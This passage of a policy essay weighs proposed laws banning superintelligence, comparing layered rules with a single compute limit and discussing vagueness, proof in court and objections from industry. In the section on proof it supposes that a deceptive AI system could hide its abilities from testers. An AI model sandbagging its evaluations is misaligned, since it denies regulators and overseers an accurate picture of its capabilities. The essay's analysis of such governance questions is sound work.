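Under this rule, Company A would have to notify the regulator before training its model and test it before the five months of internal research. The start-up with $100 million in revenue would have the same duties, because its training run is also far above any likely threshold. Company C's duty would depend on what it trained the model to do.

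Company B shows why the fifth rule cannot rely on compute. At the speed used in the earlier examples, its 5,000 copies would use only about 500 H100 chips. That is a two-hundredth of the cluster size that SB 1047 would have regulated, and many ordinary businesses might use as many to answer customers' questions. A threshold low enough to cover B would cover them too. The rule therefore depends on B recognising that what it is building needs a test, which a careless founder may not do. If B rents access to A's model, A can watch for customers who run thousands of cooperating copies, but nobody can watch a company that has downloaded the weights to its own machines.

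The last part of the sixth rule is meant to keep developers looking for dangerous abilities. For the same reason, ControlAI's draft requires the Home Secretary to create a self-reporting scheme for accidental results, open to developers that took prescribed precautions. But the offences would begin three months after the bill became law, and the scheme could take up to six. For up to three months, an honest developer with an accidental result might have to choose between staying silent and confessing to an offence.

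### Vagueness and proof

A layered rule gives courts more terms to interpret, and courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with a "serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and then guess how much risk was enough. The Court did not generally object to standards such as "substantial risk" when a jury applies them to what a defendant actually did.

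The American bill has some of the same problems. Reason reports that it defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. A developer at least knows what to test for if only those six count, but if they are examples, a jury might have to imagine how today's system could develop into something nobody has built. The penalties also cover reckless violations, so a developer could face prison for misjudging a risk that experts dispute.

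The British draft has a less obvious gap. It defines a "material" improvement in a dangerous skill, but only for clause 13, which covers precautions. The definition doesn't apply to clauses 7 and 8, which use the same phrase and can lead to a life sentence. Even under that definition, an expert would only have to see a meaningful increase in the system's own ability. An amateur who deliberately trained a small model from hopeless to mediocre at hacking might meet that test, even if far better hacking tools were already available.

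Clearer drafting could fix much of this, but proving that a system exceeds the limit would still be difficult. A court cannot directly test whether a system could overthrow the government, so prosecutors would have to combine results from narrower tests and ask experts what the system could do with all those abilities together. The defence would find experts who disagreed, and the jury could convict only if it was sure. A system capable of deceiving people might also hide its abilities from the testers.

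ControlAI's draft lets inspectors test a system without the developer watching and forbid the developer to keep the detailed results. This is useful because it stops the developer from training the system to pass. But a defendant in a criminal trial would expect to examine the evidence, so the government might have to reveal its best tests or lose the case.

These problems are much smaller for the checkpoints. A prosecutor can use emails and computer logs to show that a company started a large training run without telling anyone, or kept working after a test result reached the warning level. Most cases would probably concern the checkpoints, and the prohibition itself would mainly give officials a reason to refuse permission and companies a reason to stop early.

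### The case for a single line

Critics of layering could answer that if most cases would be decided on notices and test results anyway, a legislature should drop the definition of superintelligence and prohibit something that anyone can measure. An engineer would then know before starting a training run whether it was legal, and an inspector could check without predicting what the model might do.

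A layered ban would also demand more of the regulator, which would have to judge test results quickly, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point to the government's shortage of technical expertise. Companies could lobby over each warning level. A developer could also aim to stay just below a warning level, or treat permission to continue as proof that its system was safe. A layered ban would move AI a long way towards nuclear regulation, the strictest existing model that Ball and Ramakrishnan mention, which involves site licences, continuous inspections and security clearances.

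The best-developed proposal for a single threshold is the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations per training run. Scher and colleagues expect AI that matches people in every domain to arrive before superintelligence, and they want to halt progress before such systems can automate AI research. Governments can apply a low compute limit without having to recognise when AI becomes able to do this. The limit also suits governments that distrust each other, because inspectors can count chips.

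Clement-Jones cites the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, as evidence that countries can agree quickly on a universal threat. The protocol also supports the case for a single line, because it controls named chemicals that governments can measure in tonnes, and compute is the closest equivalent in AI.

But the treaty's compute limit doesn't cover Company B, because B trains nothing. People could also keep using models that are already above the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, whose weights anyone can download, took about 5 × 10^24 operations, five times the limit. A better way of combining copies could make such a model more dangerous without any new training. The treaty relies on a compute limit more than any other proposal does, and even it needed a second, much vaguer rule restricting research.

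A ban could instead draw a single line at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Congressman Casar called for such a ban in November and said that a "skinny bill" on it might attract Republican support, according to Reason. This would target the route to superintelligence that many people fear most, but the line is not very clear. Reason notes that the bill Casar introduced with Sanders uses the term only once and does not define it.

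AI's part in research is also a matter of degree. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Lawmakers would have to decide how much help is too much. The British draft's test of advance human approval is easy to apply in court, but a researcher could approve many plans without understanding any of them.

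A single compute limit is therefore better for a treaty whose parties mainly need to check on each other. A national regulator can go inside a company and test its systems, so it has less reason to give up a rule that also covers B, though it could still use compute as one of its checkpoints.

### Objections to any ban

Some critics object to the ban itself, wherever it attaches. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2026), an American technology policy think tank, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families, and that many of the worst risks remain speculative. It wants safety research and testing to continue alongside development.

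The objection about lost benefits is strong against the American bill's pause, which would stop work even on systems that might help find new drugs. It is weaker against a ban that covers only systems able to defeat a government. But in practice the narrower ban could also stop useful work, because a developer that can't tell how close it is to the limit may stop well before reaching it, and a cautious regulator may refuse permission for the same reason.

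The risks are speculative in the sense that nobody has built a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues reply that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that governments strictly control nuclear power and other dangers that are hundreds of times less likely. The 10% figure is a judgement that isn't based on a record of past disasters. Still, a legislature that waited for better evidence might get it only from the system it wanted to prevent. ITIF proposes testing alongside development, but that works only if somebody can act on a bad result, and Sobel told Parliament that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under human control (quoted by Pinsent Masons).

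ITIF also argues that China would keep developing advanced AI and gain a strategic advantage. Scher and colleagues largely accept this premise, since they think an American pause alone would gain little time. They conclude that the United States should seek a binding agreement with China, while ITIF wants the United States to stay ahead. The two sides disagree mainly about whether such an agreement is possible and whether a lead would make anyone safer if no one can control the resulting AI.

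This problem is even harder for Britain because a company could escape a British ban by moving its work abroad. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, could move its most advanced research to California. Britain would then lose the jobs and its inspectors' access, and the research would continue. Stan reports that the government opposes the bill, though possibly for other reasons.

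ControlAI's draft tries to address this by requiring the British government to seek a worldwide ban and to hold or co-host a ministerial meeting on it every six months. That could give Britain some influence, particularly if other countries wanted someone else to go first, but it can't make the United States or China agree.

The Alliance for Secure AI has refused to endorse the American bill, but its position is closer to that of the bills' supporters than this suggests. Roll Call reports that its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, has called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi to end reckless competition. A deal that each side could verify would probably have to start with chips and training runs.
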